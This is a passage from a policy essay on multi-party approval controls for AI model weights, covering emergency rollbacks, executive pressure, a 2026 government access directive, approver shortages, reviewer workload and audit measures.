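At 3 a.m., a faulty update stops the model from loading. One of the two engineers on the night shift takes the broken interface offline. Both then open the repair account and restore the previous approved version. The account's alarm alerts the security team, which checks that the outage is real.

The scheme does worse if the fault is a newly discovered security flaw that exists in every earlier version. Restoring an old version would not help, and a new one needs two reviewers and a working day. The affected interface stays down in the meantime, so a flaw discovered on a Friday night may leave customers without it until Tuesday. A developer could shorten the wait by paying reviewers to work weekends and counting Saturday and Sunday as working days, but the people who receive the notices would have to work weekends too.

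### An order from the chief executive

On a Friday, the chief executive tells the approvers to put a copy of the model on a business partner's servers by Monday. The scheme makes that impossible because the servers aren't registered destinations, and registering them is a change to the approval system, which takes effect three working days after approval. The copy request can't begin until Thursday and must then wait two more working days, so copying can start on Tuesday at the earliest, 11 days after the order.

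An approver who can't refuse the chief executive face to face can approve the request and then quietly alert the security team, which has time to cancel it. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar option to refer an approval to security or investigations staff afterwards. The neutral approver should have the most protection. If that person works in internal audit, the head of internal audit can report to the board's audit committee, which makes it harder for the chief executive to punish a refusal.

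The chief executive could dismiss approvers who refuse. Their accounts would close at once, but appointing replacements takes three approvals and three working days, so dismissals would shrink the pool without giving the executive control of it. An executive with the board's support could still change the rules and get the copy eventually. That seems right, since a company must be able to share its own model if it decides to. The scheme slows that decision and records who took part.

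### A sudden loss of approvers

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic employees. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. Executives had less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a New York Times report summarized by NDTV.

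Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter containing the order. The quoted wording bars "all access" to the models but doesn't specify whether approving a copy without opening the file counts as access. A cautious developer would suspend its foreign approvers until its lawyers had an answer.

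The scheme handles the first 90 minutes well, because one person can revoke access and take the models offline. If those steps had required three approvals on a Friday evening, gathering them could have taken much of the 90 minutes. The developer also knows the nationalities of its nine approvers in advance, which it doesn't for its customers.

The scheme may also be left with too few approvers. Suppose that 40% of the staff from whom the developer chose its approvers are foreign nationals. With three approvers in each department, a given department has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of losing all of them, and there is an 18% chance that at least one of the three departments does. If any three of the nine could approve a copy, the chance of having too few would be only 2.5%. Requiring one approver from each department, which makes the approvers independent, therefore also makes a shortage more likely.

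If a department has no approvers left, nobody can copy the weights. That is tolerable for a few weeks, because serving customers doesn't require new copies. But the developer also can't appoint a replacement, because each appointment requires an approval from every department. A team at AWS that lost most of its members could get stuck the same way, because the team has to approve changes to itself.

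The scheme therefore needs a recovery board of five people from outside management, any three of whom can fill vacancies among the approvers from a list of vetted reserves. The board can't approve a copy, and its appointments take effect only after three working days. Lowering the quorum would be quicker, but it would give attackers a reason to drive approvers away.

The developer should check every few months whether each department would still have an approver if it lost everyone of one nationality, in one office or from one contractor. Employment law may restrict assigning roles by nationality, so the developer should take legal advice before acting on a nationality gap, and vetting more reserves is safer than choosing approvers by nationality.

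If the AI agent that checks code changes had been running on Fable 5, the directive would also have stalled every code change, because the check is compulsory. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, so an older model could have taken over if the developer had tested it beforehand. The law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advises companies to examine how far they have integrated such models into their tools.

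After the order ended, the scheme would have been slow to return to normal. Two people could have restarted the service on July 1. But reinstating an approver counts as adding one, and July 3 was a public holiday, so approvers reinstated on June 30 could not have voted until July 7.

### Weekly workload

The scheme works only if approvers have time to read what they approve. The estimate below assumes that 100 researchers may run code near the weights and that three-quarters of them need a session in a given week.

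| Type of request | Requests per week | Approvals needed for each | Minutes per approval | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research sessions | 75 | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Interface code changes | 20 | 2 | 45 | 30 |
| Full copies | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Changes to administrator rights or the approval system | 6 | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Planted tests | 4 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

This comes to 140 decisions and about 45 hours of work a week. The 15 session approvers would each handle five requests, and the ten code reviewers would each spend three hours on four reviews. The nine people who approve copies and administrative changes would each need about 50 minutes. These loads are light enough that nobody should need to skim.

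Code changes account for two-thirds of the work and are the part most likely to grow. If AI agents wrote ten times as many changes, the reviews would take 300 hours a week, and the ten reviewers would either spend 30 hours each on them or stop reading the changes. The developer should limit the number of changes to what its reviewers can handle. Daily session expiry would also add work, raising weekly requests from 75 to 375 for little extra security behind the same cap.

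### Measures of whether approvals are real

An auditor, or the developer itself, could tell from several figures whether people are reading the requests. The thresholds are starting points that the developer should adjust with experience.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Planted requests that approvers wrongly accept | More than 5% |
| The same, for requests in a senior executive's name | Clearly higher than for other requests |
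| Code changes of over 200 lines approved in under five minutes | More than one a month |
| Large reads of the weights with no matching approval | Any |
| Approvers who can be reached | Fewer than two in any department |
| Uses of the emergency account | More than two a month |

Four planted tests a week make about 200 a year. If approvers caught all of them, their true miss rate would very probably be below 1.5%, though this estimate applies only to malicious requests that resemble the tests.

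Test requests sent in an executive's name measure whether approvers can refuse senior staff. Suppose they refuse 36 of 40 bad requests that appear to come from ordinary staff but only 24 of 40 that appear to come from a vice president. So large a gap would rarely occur by chance, and the most likely explanation is deference to rank. The executives have to agree to the tests beforehand, and approvers need to know that nobody will punish them for refusing a genuine request by mistake.

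AWS introduced test approvals in March 2026 to check that approvers can be reached, and recommends running them every 90 days (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). AWS counts an approver as inactive after they fail to answer two or more requests. Before an emergency arose, these tests would identify people who had left or stopped answering. They don't measure attention, because someone who approves every test within seconds would pass. The developer should use some of its planted requests to test both reachability and attention, so that an approver passes only by refusing promptly.

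Counting how often the emergency account is used helps little unless someone also reads the records. At Google, teams typically review their own emergency access, because colleagues can tell when someone repeatedly opens a system they don't need. A central group looks for outside intruders, whose actions may seem harmless to any one team. The imaginary developer needs both kinds of review, but its night-shift engineers shouldn't review one another alone. Someone from another team should join each review and compare the commands with the outage they were meant to fix.
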